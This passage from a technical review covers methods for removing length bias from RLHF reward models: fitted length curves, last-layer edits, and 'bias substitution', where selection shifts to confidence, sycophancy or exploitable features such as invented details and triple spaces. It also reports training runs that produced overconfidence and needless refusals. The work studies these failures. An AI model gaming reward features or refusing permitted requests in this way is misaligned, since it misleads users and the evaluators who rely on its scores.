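Counterfactual training uses pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a concise answer and a padded version of it. Answers 3 and 5 about the wine stain are almost such a pair, since they explain the same two methods, but answer 5 adds a long introduction. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) apply this idea to length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. The method depends on how the answers are rewritten, because if the padded versions also contain more mistakes, the reward model may learn to avoid the mistakes and keep its length bias.

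### A length curve in the training loss

Zhao and colleagues build their curve of reward against length into the training of the reward model. They first train a standard reward model, bias included, and fit the curve to it with the small network described earlier. In the last stage, they continue training the reward model with the loss

$$\underbrace{|\rho(r,\hat r)|}_{\text{dependence on length}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{average of } -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)}_{\text{fit to the annotators' choices}},$$

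where $\hat r$ is the small network's prediction and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two over a batch of answers. The bias changes shape as the reward model learns, so the two networks take turns, with eight training steps each.

If no function of length correlates with the score, the average score is the same at every length. This condition is stricter than ODIN's, but best-of-n can still favour long answers if their scores vary more, as in the earlier example of 150-word and 250-word answers. A training term can impose an even stricter condition by penalising the mutual information between score and length, which measures how much knowing the length helps predict the score. It is zero only if the scores have the same distribution at every length, including the same spread. But mutual information is much harder to estimate than correlation, and driving it to zero would also remove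 any credit that longer answers deserve.

The best-of-8 experiment used two language models, each with its own set of reward models. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the same language model.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Gemma2-9B, tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 148 | 73.8% | 68.3% | 179 | 65.8% | 62.9% |
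| With a length penalty | 144 | 74.5% | 69.2% | 158 | 65.6% | 62.7% |
| ODIN | 115 | 75.6% | 71.4% | 168 | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| With the fitted curve | 125 | 76.4% | 72.6% | 123 | 67.8% | 66.7% |

The fitted curve shortened the selected answers by 16% for Qwen and 31% for Gemma, and raised both kinds of win rate. The higher raw win rates are encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and these were shorter. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, but a win rate over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. The 1.2-point lead over ODIN on Qwen could therefore be chance, but the gains of about 4 points over the standard models are more convincing.

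On a fixed test set, the standard Qwen-based model was 24 points more accurate when the preferred answer was the longer one. ODIN reduced this gap to 19 points and the fitted curve reduced it to 8, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Yet in best-of-8, ODIN selected shorter answers than the fitted curve did. A smaller gap on fixed pairs therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will select shorter answers.

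The correlation in the loss is computed across answers to many prompts at once, which is also why pooled calibration overcorrected. There is some evidence that the new reward models don't overcorrect. Each pair in the accuracy test answers a single prompt, and the models were still slightly more accurate when the preferred answer was longer.

Zhao and colleagues also used their reward models to relabel comparisons for direct preference optimisation. Length fell further there, from 254 to 174 tokens for Qwen and from 267 to 189 for Gemma.

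### Editing the last layer

The method in *BiasReducer* leaves all the activations of a trained reward model alone and changes only the weights $w$ in the final step, $r = w\cdot h + b$. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. It has four steps:

1. Train a small network to summarise the activations in a short list of numbers, with one number assigned to each attribute. The number for length has to follow differences in word count, and answers rewritten to be longer or shorter show the network which direction means "longer". A separate term absorbs whatever all the rewrites have in common, so that the network doesn't mistake the rewriter's style for an attribute.
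2. For each attribute $a$, calculate the direction $C_a$ in which the activations vary together with its number $z_a$.
3. Subtract part of this direction from the weights:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

4. For a new set of prompts, rank the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores, and apply either the top edit or a combination of up to four. This step needs no preference labels.

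The product $w\cdot C_a$ is the covariance between the reward and the attribute's numerical value, and the edit multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, this covariance is zero on the data used to calculate $C_a$. The edit is the same operation as the projection in *One Bias After Another*, but with a different direction.

However, the search for $\lambda$ goes up to 2, and any value above 1 reverses the dependence. The researchers choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by at most two points, a rule that doesn't favour values near 1. For one reward model, the length edit used $\lambda = 1.5$. By itself, that edit would make the score favour short answers half as strongly as the original score favoured long ones.

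The paper compares its edits with two kinds of further training, one based on Liu and colleagues' method and one on counterfactual pairs. Each figure is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five reward models.

| Change to the reward model | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Training with borrowed answers | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
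| Training with counterfactual pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| One edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| Up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The edits did best on all three tests, but the largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is hard to interpret. That test contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a program that always chose the shorter one would score 100%, and a high score could reflect overcorrection as easily as correction. The comparison may also understate how well Liu and colleagues' method works, because they designed it for training a reward model, not for repairing a finished one.

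One result conflicts with the lesson from pooled calibration. When the researchers calculated the directions from answers to many prompts together, the average gains from a single edit on the three tests were 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. The gains fell to 2.3, −0.8 and −0.7 points when they used differences between two answers to the same prompt. Differences within a prompt should be more relevant to best-of-n, but the paper reports this comparison only for fixed pairs.

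Its best-of-n experiment is more informative about overcorrection. This table shows the results for up to four edits, with the change from the unedited reward model in brackets.

| Model writing the answers | n | Average words | Quality (1 to 10) | Unnecessarily verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 221 (−25) | 4.97 (+0.13) | 55% (−10) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 220 (−33) | 4.85 (+0.03) | 55% (−9) |
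| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 228 (−37) | 4.97 (+0.01) | 59% (−6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16 | 225 (−38) | 4.39 (+0.23) | 57% (−13) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64 | 218 (−45) | 4.58 (+0.04) | 57% (−15) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 256 | 225 (−42) | 4.49 (+0.06) | 62% (−12) |

With Qwen at n = 256, the answers selected by the edited reward model were 228 words long instead of 265, and the share of verbose answers fell from 65% to 59%. Quality was 4.97 with the edited model and 4.96 with the original. The pattern is similar in the other five rows. The selected answers were 10% to 17% shorter, and a judge considered them about equally good. That is a real benefit, but the edits did not help best-of-n find clearly better answers.

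The selected answers also grew less with n. Between n = 16 and n = 256, they lengthened by 7 words for Qwen instead of 19, and for Llama they were the same length at both values of n. If the edited score had strongly favoured short answers to the same prompt, the selected answers should have become shorter as n increased.

Making a single edit to the reward model worked almost as well as combining four. With one edit, the model selected answers that were 5 to 10 words longer than with all four. Their quality was on average 0.10 points above that of the unedited model's selections, compared with 0.08 for the combination.

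### How another feature can take the place of length

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) raises an objection to all of these methods. Removing length from a score doesn't weaken selection, so if the score also rewards a confident tone, selection can shift towards confidence, and the returned answers may get both shorter and worse. The paper calls this bias substitution.

It compares the answers obtained with the original and corrected scores, then classifies the correction by how their true quality changes and whether any unwanted feature other than length changes.

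| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution, harmless |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution, harmful |

Overcorrection here means any loss of quality without a shift to another unwanted feature, including but not limited to a score that favours short answers. The paper adds that the outcome may also depend on the data used to fit the correction. Human annotators and language-model judges may associate length with other features differently, so a correction can succeed when fitted to one group's labels and fail when fitted to the other's.

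The central claim is that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. The proof concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but a best-of-n version needs only the expected maximum. Suppose a score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. Readers care only about quality, and the three features are unrelated in the fixed test set. Correcting for length leaves a score of confidence plus quality.

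In language model A's answers, the features are also unrelated. In language model B's answers, longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.5) and less confident (−0.5), perhaps because they include more caveats. For normally distributed features, best-of-n raises the average of feature $x_j$ by

$$m_n\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\,s)}{\sigma_s},$$

where $s$ is the score and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. The table shows the result for n = 64, in standard deviations above the average ordinary answer.

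| Language model | Length, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4, 0 | 1.4, 1.7 | 1.4, 1.7 |
| B | 1.4, 0 | 0.7, 1.7 | 2.0, 1.7 |

The correction improves quality for model A and reduces it for model B. The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in both cases, so no result on that test set could have predicted the difference. Measuring only the length of the selected answers wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the extra length disappears for both models.

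Confidence rises even for model A, where confidence is unrelated to length. Best-of-64 still picks an answer about 2.34 standard deviations above the average score when length no longer contributes, so the rest of the score has to contribute more. A correction to best-of-n will therefore rarely leave all the other features unchanged, and a small increase in one of them isn't a failure if quality rises too.

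Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance and 0.61 with reinforcement learning performance. A developer can use such a test to reject poor reward models, but not to show that a particular correction worked.

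Reward models also give higher scores for other features, which could take the place of length. Wang and colleagues rewrote answers without changing their length and scored them with Skywork-Llama-8B. Of the 17 features they tested, 10 raised the reward model's score but made answers worse according to a language-model judge. These included triple spaces between words, invented details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

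Length and sycophancy also appear to be linked. In one study, eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A reward model that stops favouring length could therefore select more flattery. The researchers found no reliable link with length when they asked the models for a plain verdict instead.

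### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The researchers tested for substitution directly by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a small group of answers to each prompt, here four, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran the training with four random seeds for each penalty.

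They then asked the trained models 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had them state how confident they were in each answer. They checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
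| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, stated confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. A correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one 65% of the time, down from 72% without the penalty. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

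The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages caveats because they add words. Earlier work suggests that reward models already score hedged answers lower, so both parts of the reward favour confident statements.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the length penalty did harm than that the reward replaced length with another feature. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, because confidence rose by 4 and accuracy fell by 15. The researchers did not test whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence, and they did not count refusals. If the penalty damaged the model's answers in some other way and confidence rose as a by-product, the result would be closer to overcorrection.

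The larger penalty was also stronger than necessary. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, and a penalty of 4 brought length back to about where it started. At that strength, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of statistical significance. Clear damage appeared when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The 41% accuracy figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%.

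Length penalties don't always lead to overconfidence. The paper cites experiments by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive caution, with needless refusals. They used a different reward model and showed this through examples, but didn't measure how often it happened.

### What would carry over to best-of-n

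None of this work used best-of-n sampling, but GRPO and best-of-n both depend on differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If a corrected score ranks a short, confident and wrong answer above a longer one with proper caveats, GRPO makes such answers more likely and best-of-n returns them. The shift towards confidence could therefore occur in both on open-ended prompts, where candidates differ in how much they hedge.

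The fall in TriviaQA accuracy is less likely to carry over to best-of-n. GRPO trained the model on one set of prompts, and accuracy then fell on a different kind of question. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so its answers without reranking stay as accurate as before. Answers to trivia questions are also short and similar in length, so a length correction has little effect on them. And any shift can go no further than the most confident of the n candidates.

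### Testing the selected answers

*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes testing the corrected reward model by using it for best-of-n or a short training run, then examining the resulting answers. Researchers should compare these with answers obtained with the original reward model on true quality and on at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should use two or more language models from different families and a judge of quality that does not share the reward model's faults.

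If quality falls, the paper recommends repeating the test with a fraction of the correction. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, and weakening it won't help. The paper also recommends reporting how much a correction changes the spread of the scores. The spread matters for reinforcement learning, where larger score differences have a larger effect, but not for best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the candidates.

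The test takes fairly little work for best-of-n because the candidates already exist. The original and corrected reward models can rank the same pool, and a judge has to rate only the two winners for each prompt. The paper surveyed 30 works on correcting biases, and none reported all the evidence needed to establish success. The best-of-n experiments on the methods above don't report all of it either.

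| Experiment | Values of n | Language models | Features measured besides length and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed answers (Liu and colleagues) | 8, 64 | 1 | A planted opening phrase |
| ODIN and the fitted curve (Zhao and colleagues) | 8 | 2, each with its own reward models | None |
| Edits to the last layer (*BiasReducer*) | 16, 64, 256 | 2, with the same reward model | Verbosity |
| Calibration and projection (*Reward Bias Substitution*) | 64 | 1 | None |

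*BiasReducer* comes closest. It used one reward model with two language models from different families, and a separate judge of quality. The judge also had instructions to mark sycophancy and unsupported confidence, but the best-of-n results include neither. The paper reports sycophancy only for its GRPO experiment, where the rate was 4% with the edited reward and 8% with the original for Qwen, and 3% and 11% for Llama. This is weak evidence against a shift to sycophancy, since the evaluation covered 100 prompts. The GRPO table doesn't report unsupported confidence either.

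Zhao and colleagues' higher win rates suggest that their correction did not cause serious harm, but win rates could also have risen if answers had become both better and more overconfident. The best-of-64 comparison in *Reward Bias Substitution* doesn't meet the paper's own standard, because it did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers.

Editing several attributes at once leaves fewer features that selection can shift to. But the paper points out that even if every result were good, that would show only that none of the measured features had replaced length. For example, tracking length, confidence and sycophancy would not have revealed Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for triple spaces between words.
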